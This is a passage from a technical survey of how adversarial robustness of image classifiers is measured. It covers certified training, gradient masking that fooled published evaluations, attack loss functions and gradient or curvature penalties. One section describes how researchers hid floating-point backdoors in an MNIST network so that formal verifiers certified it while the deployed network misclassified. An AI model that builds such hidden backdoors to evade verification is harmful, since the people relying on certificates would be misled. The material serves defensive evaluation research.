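| N-FGSM | 37.76% / 0 | 7.13% / 0 | 0.23% / 0 | 0.02% / 0 |
| ForwAbs | 37.92% / 0 | 17.61% / 0 | 14.39% / 0.46% | 4.31% / 0 |

Interval bound propagation (IBP) training doesn't use attacks, but on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 it gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack than training with ten-step PGD. IBP's lead at 16/255 is within the margin of error. At 8/255, the usual perturbation size, IBP was more than ten points behind, and it also did clearly worse on CIFAR-100.

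Interval penalties helped most where one-step training had led to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network remains robust to the one-step attack used in training but loses nearly all its robustness to stronger ones. At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, adding the ForwAbs penalty to N-FGSM, a one-step method, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.23% to 14.39%. Controlling the intervals can therefore improve robustness under attack even when, as here, hardly any images become certifiable.

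How well certified training compares also depends on how good the adversarial training is. In *CTBENCH*, SABR's 36.11% accuracy under attack at 8/255 was slightly above PGD's 35.93%, but EDAC reached 42.48%, and the ten-step PGD training of De Palma and colleagues reached 40.14% with the same kind of architecture. All four results are far below that of the top RobustBench entry, which is a much larger network. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) states that nobody yet knows how to train highly accurate classifiers with guaranteed robustness.

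### Is a certified bound a direct metric?

Ou and colleagues classify certified bounds as indirect metrics, and the architecture search method DSRNA used one as its objective. But verifiers and attacks both estimate the lowest margin within the perturbation budget. If a complete verifier finishes on every image, certified accuracy equals true robust accuracy, a guarantee that no Jacobian norm or curvature measure can provide.

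When the verifier does not finish, certified accuracy depends on how easy the network is to verify as well as how robust it is, as De Palma's CIFAR-10 teacher shows. Accuracy under a weak attack also depends on more than robustness, but it still counts as a direct metric.

Classifying the result as direct or indirect makes more sense than classifying the method. A valid certificate is direct evidence about the prediction it covers, and stronger evidence than any failed attack. Failure to certify a prediction is weak evidence of fragility, so low certified accuracy is a poor proxy for low robustness. For the IBP-trained network in *CTBENCH* at 8/255, certified and attacked accuracy differ by only 0.2 points, so it hardly matters which one is used. For the teacher, certified accuracy provides almost no information about robustness.

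### When a certificate is wrong

All of this assumes that the certificates are valid. A Lipschitz certificate is invalid if a layer's constant is larger than the designer believes. Lai and colleagues warn about two earlier methods for building orthogonal layers, SOC and LOT, which rely on repeated approximation. SOC truncates an infinite series, which can push a layer's constant above 1. LOT uses Newton's method, which produced a non-orthogonal layer when they started training from a common type of random weights.

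Attacks can expose such errors, because no attack within the certified radius should change the prediction for a certified image. Lai and colleagues support their certificates by noting that BRONet's accuracy under attack was always higher than its certified accuracy. This is a weak test when the two figures are 22 percentage points apart. Attacking each certified image individually would be a stricter test, though it still could not prove that the certificates are valid.

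Verifiers analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network runs on a computer that rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which covers the exact network, from practical soundness, which covers the outputs of the deployed one. Theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, because rounding makes the result depend on precision and on the order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, where the 1 is lost in rounding.

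The team used this effect to hide backdoors in a small MNIST network. They added neurons whose output depends on how the computer carries out a sum, and used that output to trigger deliberate misclassification. One such neuron adds 512 ones, then a huge number ω, then −ω. In that order, the result is 512. If ω comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which activates the backdoor. The result is always 512 in exact arithmetic, so a correct analysis that assumes exact arithmetic misses the backdoor.

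The backdoors worked in ordinary software. A network with a backdoor that took effect only in 32-bit arithmetic had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. A network with another backdoor, run in PyTorch on a GPU, had 0.11% accuracy when images were processed one at a time and 98.11% when they were processed in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on these networks, including versions of CROWN and the verifier used in *CTBENCH*. A practically sound verifier should have certified no images. All ten missed the precision-based backdoor and the backdoor with 512 ones, and six also missed an easier-to-detect backdoor based on the order of addition. All ten detected the easiest backdoor, whose harmful output already lay within the intervals the verifiers computed.

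The networks in this experiment were deliberately sabotaged, so the results do not show how often certificates fail for networks that nobody has tampered with. Even among the sabotaged networks, the backdoor with 512 ones did not activate in any of the eight computing environments tested. Rounding differences in untampered networks are usually tiny, so the images most at risk are probably those whose certified margin is close to zero. Someone who receives a network from an untrusted source has more reason to worry, because a certificate for the exact network does not rule out a backdoor in the deployed one.

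Even in exact arithmetic, the verifier would analyse a different network from the deployed one. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verification to require strong assumptions about the deployment. If the computer always adds numbers in the same known order, interval bounds are valid for the deployed network as long as the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find an order that gives valid bounds for all the others, a problem the team suspects is NP-hard.

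## Cases in which a stronger attack overturned a measurement

Researchers have repeatedly published high robust accuracies for networks that later attacks broke almost completely. The usual cause is gradient masking, which can also make proxies inaccurate, including one designed to work without attacks.

### Gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, uses "gradient masking" for any defence that works by making the gradient useless to an attacker, whether or not the defender intends this. The gradient may be close to zero, point in the wrong direction or be too noisy.

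Suppose a network first rounds every colour value to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The input gradient norm and the Jacobian norm are also zero, which looks like perfect robustness. But a change that pushes values over a rounding threshold still reaches the rest of the network, which is as fragile as it would be without the rounding. The attack and the proxies agree only because they all use the same gradient, so their agreement is not independent evidence of robustness.

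Gradient masking doesn't always mislead both PGD and proxies such as the gradient norm. If the loss surface is bumpy, PGD can get stuck at a low local maximum, but the gradients and curvature around the image may well be large. The gradient norm would then make the network look fragile.

Masking is also a matter of degree, according to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022). Someone who suspects masking now has to design an attack that gets around it, which takes time and skill. The paper argues for a metric that would reveal masking without a custom attack, much as validation accuracy reveals overfitting.

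Sometimes the accuracy figures alone reveal gradient masking. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). By the end of training, it correctly classified 75.43% of unaltered images but 94.22% of images perturbed by FGSM. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a competent attack can't raise accuracy. Ten steps of PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 1.49%, and APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD with adjustable steps, reduced it to zero.

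### CLEVER and the staircase

The designers of CLEVER wanted a robustness score that did not depend on any attack. To estimate the local Lipschitz constant that the score requires, they sample gradients in a ball around the image. The largest gradient in a random sample would usually be too small, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* extrapolates from many samples:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball, compute the gradient norm of the predicted class's lead over another class at each, and keep the largest.
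2. Do this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is one of the three families of distributions that the maxima of large samples can approach, and it has a finite upper end. The fitted upper end is the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the lead by this estimate. If the result is larger than the ball's radius, use the radius instead.

This takes 512,000 gradients for each image and wrong class, so CLEVER with these settings requires far more computation than AutoAttack.

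The reverse Weibull distribution fitted the maxima well for nearly all images. In most cases, the score was smaller than the perturbation found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small adversarial perturbations. But for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the ℓ2 score was larger than the attack's perturbation for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. These images therefore had adversarial examples closer than the estimated lower bound, although the CLEVER team describes the differences as fairly small.

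Goodfellow argues that gradient masking can make the CLEVER score far too high. His counterexample places a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network. The function rounds each colour value to one of 255 steps, which hardly affects the predictions because standard images have only 256 levels. But the gradient is zero at almost every point, so CLEVER samples only zeros and scores the network as if its output were constant.

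CLEVER is only meant for Lipschitz continuous functions, and a staircase is not one, so Goodfellow replaces the jumps with steep ramps. The narrower the ramps, the less likely a random sample is to land on one. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, 512,000 samples give about 1.6 billion chances to hit a ramp. A single hit would reveal a very steep slope, so the ramps would have to be extremely narrow for CLEVER to miss them. The counterexample proves that CLEVER can fail, but a network like this is unlikely to arise by accident.

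Goodfellow also argues that CLEVER can fail in ordinary software, because the gradient of a saturated sigmoid unit can round to exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

The CLEVER team replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) that CLEVER avoids softmax saturation by using the scores before the softmax, and that its random samples are likely to escape small regions with masked gradients. For layers without a useful gradient, they proposed applying the layer as usual on the forward pass but treating it on the backward pass as if it left the image unchanged. This requires access to the network's internals, which they said CLEVER was always meant to have.

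They tested this fix on an ImageNet classifier with two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. When the target was the most likely wrong class, the average score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with coarser colour levels and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masking no longer inflated the score.

This fix handles the staircase example only for users who know which layer masks the gradient, and Goodfellow had already accepted that an informed user could remove the staircase. The fix does not detect masking that nobody suspects, so the objection about silent failures still stands. The team's second-order version of CLEVER, which samples curvature, has the same problem because a staircase also has zero curvature almost everywhere.

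### Logit pairing

A month before publishing this objection, Goodfellow had co-written *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which proposed a defence that soon had a similar problem. Logits are the class scores before the softmax. The method trains a network on unaltered images and adds a penalty on the distance between the logits for an image and for an attacked version of it. A small penalty can mean either that the network is stable or that the attack used in training was ineffective.

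Adversarial logit pairing had a claimed accuracy of 27.9% on ImageNet against targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce one particular wrong class, at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Standard adversarial training had an accuracy of 1.5%. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a released network and found an accuracy of 0.6%. Their attack produced the chosen class for 98.6% of images. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

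The stronger attack was standard PGD run for more steps. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the defenders' own evaluation code already lowered accuracy significantly, and the final attack ran for up to 1,000 steps. Plots of the loss around test images showed that logit pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the image. PGD still succeeded, but it took longer. The defenders acknowledged the result but said that the published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 0.6% therefore compares two different networks.

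Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, avoided this problem by running weak and strong attacks on the same networks. They also tested two methods from the original paper that need less computation. Clean logit pairing encourages similar logits for pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The perturbation budgets were 76.5/255 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10, twice the usual budget for the latter. The strong attack used more and larger steps than the weak one and restarted from up to 10,000 random points on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

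| Training method | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, strong PGD | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strong PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |

Under default PGD, logit squeezing looked better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but almost all of its apparent robustness disappeared under the strong attack. Adversarial logit pairing was much more robust to that attack and slightly outperformed adversarial training on both datasets. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this advantage was real or due to a distorted loss surface. On Tiny ImageNet, their strong attack reduced the accuracy of a released logit-pairing network from 31.8% to 3.6%.

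The bumps that trap PGD can also trap an attack that doesn't need the network's gradients. SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, left the logit-squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST from a single start.

### ABanditNAS-10

In *Anti-Bandit Neural Architecture Search for Model Defense*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced a search algorithm that gradually discards a network's weakest building blocks. The best CIFAR-10 network it found, ABanditNAS-10, had 58.74% accuracy under seven steps of PGD and 50.51% under 20 steps. They listed 50.0% and 45.8% for an adversarially trained Wide-ResNet with nearly nine times as many parameters. They described their own figures as the best of several unstable results.

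Ou and colleagues later ran stronger attacks at the usual budget of 8/255. The table compares their results for ABanditNAS-10 and two other adversarially trained networks. NADAR also comes from an architecture search.

| Attack | ABanditNAS-10 | ResNet-18 | NADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.64% | 84.09% | 86.23% |
| FGSM, one step | 81.31% | 54.64% | 60.46% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 50.51% | 45.86% | 53.43% |
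| PGD, 100 steps | 45.73% | 45.53% | 53.06% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 29.31% | 44.54% | 52.64% |
| AutoAttack | 16.03% | 43.22% | 50.44% |

Of the 11 networks tested, ABanditNAS-10 had the highest accuracy under FGSM, by almost 19 percentage points, and the lowest under AutoAttack. Its accuracy was 65 points lower under AutoAttack than under FGSM, compared with a drop of 10 or 11 points for the other two networks in the table. Ou and colleagues conclude that it is not robust.

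Their transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and applies it to another, also point to gradient masking in ABanditNAS-10. FGSM, which takes one step along the network's own gradient, was unusually ineffective against it. FGSM left 81.31% accuracy, while perturbations produced by 20 steps of PGD on Ou's own network left 67.80%. For AdvRush, another network in the comparison, FGSM was the stronger attack, leaving 59.98% accuracy compared with 64.65% under transferred perturbations from the same source.

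It is unclear why the gradients are so uninformative. One-step adversarial training is a known cause of gradient masking, and Chen and colleagues used it during the search, but they trained the final CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD.

### A multi-resolution ensemble

AutoAttack exposed the weakness of ABanditNAS-10, but it overestimated the robustness of a later defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). This defence feeds the network several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. CrossMax first rescales the scores so that no single layer or class dominates. Then, for each class, it takes a middle-ranking score, such as the third highest, instead of the average, so an attacker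 gains little by fooling one layer completely.

Without adversarial training, the defence reached about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, at a budget of 8/255. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had a second reason to believe it was robust. Attacks on the network produced changes that people could interpret, such as features of the target class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce what looks like noise. They hypothesised that a network will be robust if attacks on it typically look interpretable, which in effect makes interpretability another indirect metric.

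In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the defence with the published code and attacked 100 test images per dataset. Each row from the third onwards adds a change to the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
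| Perturbations computed with averaging in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The defence masked its gradients in two ways. The random changes made the loss surface extremely spiky, and CrossMax made it harder to optimise. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average gave the attacker a smoother network, and perturbations crafted on that network also fooled the original. The final figures could be off by several points because they come from only 100 images, but that error is small compared with the 50-point drop on CIFAR-10.

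The result is also evidence against using interpretability as a proxy for robustness, because many of the network's perturbations are interpretable, yet it withstands few attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that interpretable gradients do not guarantee robustness, although many robust networks have them.

The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported near-zero accuracy. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded its perturbation budget. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and applied the 8/255 limit relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. The perturbation had reached about 30.5/255 by the fourth round and could reach 160/255 after 20. The attackers acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version.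 They now save the finished adversarial images and check them with a separate program. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy only if every perturbation stays within the budget.

Fort still considers the defence's robustness non-trivial, citing a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers. Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. A lecture audience that saw two attacked images and a short list of classes mostly chose the network's wrong answers, such as "road" for a house. Two images are too few to show how often people agree with the network's errors.

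### Adversarial loss and adversarial error

Adversarial loss can also mislead when the gradients are informative, because cross-entropy does not measure errors. For example, it depends on the scale of the network's scores, which does not affect the network's decisions. Walter and colleagues deliberately masked gradients by scaling up a network's last layer, and Croce and Hein found the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The defence's scores were so large that the computed gradient was zero for almost every colour value, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more successful.

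To remove this dependence, Croce and Hein developed the difference of logits ratio loss:

DLR(x, y) = −m(x) / (s₁ − s₃)

Here m(x) is the margin, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is positive only when the network is wrong, and rescaling all the scores leaves it unchanged. Across 43 networks, average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the plain margin and 48.53% with the new loss. Replacing cross-entropy with the new loss lowered the average by more than five points.

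Robey and colleagues point out another problem, which would remain even if an attack always found the highest possible cross-entropy. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, but the loss is −log 0.11, or about 2.21. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The prediction is wrong, but the loss is only about 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose the first perturbation and miss the adversarial example.

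With the same numbers, adversarial loss and robust accuracy could also rank two networks in opposite orders. If every image's worst case looked like the first perturbation for network A and like the second for network B, A would have the higher adversarial loss but 100% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for B.

Robey and colleagues say that the loss can grow arbitrarily large without causing an error. But this requires more and more classes, because with K classes, a loss above log K always means an error. With two classes the problem disappears, because the loss rises exactly when the margin falls.

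Robey and colleagues instead propose maximising the lead of each wrong class over the correct one. An adversarial example exists if the highest lead within the perturbation budget is positive, and none exists if it is negative. This holds for any network, unlike Gowal and colleagues' guarantee for MultiTargeted. However, it applies only to the true maximum, which no practical attack is sure to find in a deep network.

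The BETA attack runs a separate search for each wrong class. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, accuracy under 30 steps of BETA differed from accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points. For a ResNet-18 trained with PGD, accuracy was 43.64% under ten steps of BETA and 45.91% under 40 steps of PGD with cross-entropy. Using cross-entropy as the attack objective therefore overstated this network's robust accuracy by about two points, far less than masking did in the earlier cases.

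### How often measurements fail

One broken network proves that a metric can fail, but a collection of such cases doesn't show how often this happens, because researchers tend to re-test defences with surprising claimed results and successful attacks are easier to publish than unsuccessful ones.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers published at leading conferences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 classifiers, up to a quarter of the sample. The classifiers came from papers proposing defences, mostly before AutoAttack existed, so these proportions may not apply to newer work. The re-test covered only accuracy under attack, so it gives little evidence of how often a proxy such as CLEVER fails.

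AutoAttack fixes several causes of these errors, including poorly chosen settings and sensitivity to the scale of the scores. Using the same attack on every network also makes the results easier to compare. But a fixed attack can't adapt to an unfamiliar defence such as the multi-resolution ensemble. RobustBench's rules would have excluded that defence because of its random components. For each network it accepts, the leaderboard gives the best known robust accuracy alongside the AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. An entry can therefore be corrected if someone develops a stronger attack.

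Researchers can also test the attack itself. Zhang and colleagues used a method by Zimmermann and colleagues that replaces a network's last layer and retrains it so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should then succeed every time. The attack in the original evaluation of the multi-resolution ensemble succeeded only 60% of the time, so this test would have exposed the problem before anyone designed a stronger attack. Even a 100% success rate would not have proved the evaluation sound, because adversarial examples for the original last layer may be harder to find.

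## Training experiments that optimise a proxy

If a large input gradient makes a network fragile, then training the network to have a smaller one should make it more robust. Researchers test ideas like this by adding a proxy to the training loss:

training loss = average of L(x, y) + λ · (proxy at x)

The number λ sets the strength of this penalty. Researchers train one network with the penalty and one without, keeping the architecture, data and training schedule the same, and then attack both. An adversarially trained network with the same perturbation budget serves as a benchmark.

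If the penalised network withstands a strong attack better, then lowering the proxy in this way improved robustness. The experiment does not test whether the proxy predicts which of two unrelated networks is more robust. It also needs a stronger attack than an ordinary evaluation does, because gradient descent reduces the penalty in whatever way is easiest, which can include making the gradients uninformative.

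### Early gradient penalties

The oldest penalty of this kind, from 1992, adds the squared length of the input gradient, λ‖g‖₂², to the loss. The method is called double backpropagation because one backward pass computes g and a second differentiates the penalty with respect to the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence by training small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and printed letters, and measuring their accuracy under single-step attacks.

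The penalised networks did well against perturbations computed on other networks. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for perturbations up to the size used in training, and the penalty was generally better for larger ones. But the penalised networks looked vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients. Single-step and transferred attacks are weak, so these results provide little evidence about worst-case robustness.

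Defensive distillation, one of the comparison defences, can make such attacks fail without making the network robust. It divides the scores by a constant, here 50, during training but not afterwards, so the final scores are 50 times as large. On the digits and letters, the gradients vanished, so the fast gradient sign method left the images unchanged. The apparent robustness disappeared when Ross and Doshi-Velez used perturbations from a different network.

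Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, penalised the largest gradient norm in each training batch, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the loss. They also tried a final layer that keeps each score s between −t and t by replacing it with t·tanh(s/t), where t is learned during training. The table shows their results under PGD for a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training.

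| Change to ordinary training | Largest gradient norm on test images | Accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.1 | Accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.88 | 61.9% | 1.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.71 | 70.7% | 8.8% |
| Tanh layer | 13.94 | 67.4% | 19.1% |
| Both | 6.88 | 75.0% | 15.6% |

At the small ℓ2 budget, the two networks with the smallest gradients were the most accurate, as the first-order estimate would suggest. This pattern did not hold at 8/255. The tanh layer raised accuracy more than the penalty did, even though it left the largest gradient unchanged. Adding the penalty to the tanh network halved the gradient but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The gap between the two methods was larger in a 34-layer network, where accuracy at 8/255 was 0.04% with the penalty and 26.7% with the tanh layer.

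Some of the tanh layer's benefit may come from gradient masking, since a saturated tanh shrinks gradients without moving the decision boundary. Finlay and colleagues also ran the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients, and found it weaker than PGD on every network. This is evidence against masking, but they ran the attack on only 1,000 images for at most 5,000 iterations, and the work predates AutoAttack. Their best network at 8/255 used the tanh layer and one-step adversarial training, without a gradient penalty. It kept 37.6% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for the multi-step adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

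### Penalising the Jacobian

Penalising the loss gradient does not guarantee a small Jacobian, because the gradient, J(x)ᵀ(p − e), can be tiny even when J(x), the Jacobian of the scores, is large. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (Wu and Li, 2024) therefore penalises the Jacobian itself. For ℓ2 attacks, the penalty is λε times the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm. For ℓ∞ attacks, it is λε times the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries.

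They justify the ℓ∞ version as follows. Each entry of p − e has absolute value at most 1, so the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient is at most the sum of the Jacobian's absolute entries. With λ = 1, the penalised loss therefore bounds the first-order estimate of the adversarial loss from above. It does not bound the adversarial loss itself, because the estimate leaves out curvature.

The experiment trained a five-layer ReLU network on only 1,000 MNIST images. A moderate penalty cut the squared Jacobian norm from 1,280 to 10.3 and raised accuracy from 69.2% to 86.7% under a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 89.5% to 93.3%, but this explains only a small part of the gain under attack. A penalty ten times as strong cut the squared norm further, to 3.1, but raised accuracy under attack by less than one more percentage point.

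The network can't just have shrunk its scores, because that would not have changed any decisions. But the test was easy. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.03, a tenth of the usual 0.3 for MNIST, and the network without a penalty already kept 70.3% accuracy under that attack. Wu and Li did not compare the penalty with adversarial training or test it with AutoAttack.

### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

For years, gradient penalties seemed far inferior to adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came close to adversarial training on ImageNet with this loss:

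0.8 · L(x, y) + 1.2 · ε‖g‖₁

With both weights set to 1, this would equal the first-order estimate of the adversarial loss for an ℓ∞ attacker. They computed the gradient only at unaltered images. Their network was a Swin Transformer, an image classifier that uses attention to relate parts of a picture. All robust accuracies in the table were measured under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Unaltered images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
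|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training, three PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At the standard budget of 4/255, training with the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in about 63% of the time per batch. The gap in robust accuracy is smaller at smaller budgets, although the adversarially trained network might have done better if it had been trained at those budgets. Raising the weight of the penalty from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 1.5 points.

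The activation function seems to explain much of the earlier failure. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape, and trained both versions with the same penalty and schedule.

| Training method | Activation | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
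| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial training | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |

Smooth activation functions raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the penalty and by one point with adversarial training. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so the input gradient can jump too, and gradient descent cannot reliably reduce a quantity that jumps. Without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, training could collapse even in smooth networks.

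The gain does not appear to come from gradient masking. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Perturbations generated on the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, compared with 54% under 100 steps of PGD on the penalised network itself. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy from 46.66% to 39.60% for a penalised ResNet-18 and from 48.85% to 42.05% for an adversarially trained one. Both lost about seven points, so PGD overestimated their robustness by similar amounts.

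The gradient penalty also avoided the catastrophic overfitting of one-step adversarial training, although Finlay and colleagues proved that the two objectives differ only by terms of order ε². At epoch 57, a Swin Transformer trained on one-step attacks had 52% accuracy under the one-step attack, but only 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD.

### Curvature and local linearity

A gradient penalty ignores how quickly the gradient grows away from the image. CURE, the method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built on their curvature analysis, penalises that growth:

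λ‖∇L(x + hz, y) − ∇L(x, y)‖²

As in their curvature measure, z follows the signs of the gradient. The step h is 1.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. They fine-tuned ordinarily trained networks with this penalty for 20 epochs, raising h gradually at the start.

Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 to reduce the curvature of its loss raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to 36.3%, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Adversarial training reached 43.7%. A larger WideResNet reached 41.4% with curvature reduction and 45.8% with adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose as curvature fell during fine-tuning. A gradient-free attack left the WideResNet with 44.5% accuracy, more than the 41.1% under longer PGD runs, so there was no sign of gradient masking.

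Most of the gain survived stronger tests. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the two CURE networks, accuracy fell to 33.70% and 38.50%. The larger network remained about five and a half percentage points behind the network trained by Mądry and colleagues. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may control higher-order effects that a curvature penalty misses, or that their own settings were not optimal.

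Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the error of the first-order estimate directly, without assuming that the loss is quadratic:

γ(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y) − g · δ|

By this definition, no allowed perturbation can raise the loss by more than |g · δ| + γ(x). The local linearity regulariser (LLR) penalises both terms. At each training step, a short PGD-like search finds the δ where the linear estimate is furthest off, and the trainer adds a multiple of that error and a multiple of |g · δ| to the loss. LLR is only partly indirect because it evaluates the loss on perturbed inputs.

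A loss could in principle be perfectly linear and very steep, which would make γ alone useless as a penalty. Cross-entropy bends as the probabilities change, however, so a steep slope usually comes with a large linearity error. Qin and colleagues derive an approximate bound on |g · δ| in terms of γ and the probability of the correct class. Penalising γ alone gave 49.38% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding the gradient term raised this to 51.13%. The gain was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy under attack rose from 41.3% to 47.0%.

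The competing methods were retrained with the same WideResNet and smooth activation. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for MultiTargeted and for a weaker, untargeted attack directed at whichever wrong class currently scores highest.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Untargeted attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
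| LLR | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weaker, untargeted attack and LLR ranks first under the stronger one, so a comparison using only the untargeted attack would have reached the opposite conclusion. Retraining CURE also raised its accuracy under MultiTargeted by almost eight points from the published network's 37.57%. Qin and colleagues attribute such improvements mainly to the learning rate schedule. Researchers who compare a new penalty with a competitor's published network can therefore credit the penalty with gains that come from other changes in training.

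LLR's result held up under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured 52.84% robust accuracy for a deeper WideResNet trained with LLR, almost the same as the published 52.81%, which came from an attack that needed much more computation. But adversarial training had also improved. In the same comparison, a network that Rice and colleagues trained adversarially with early stopping reached 53.42%.

On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR had 47.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. It needed two search steps per update instead of 30, which cut training from 36 hours to 7. These figures come from 1,000 images, and Qin and colleagues did not run the MultiTargeted attack because looping over 1,000 classes took too long. At 16/255, both methods had less than 7% accuracy under attack, and LLR's accuracy on unaltered images was about 13 points lower than adversarial training's.

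### Flatness in the weights

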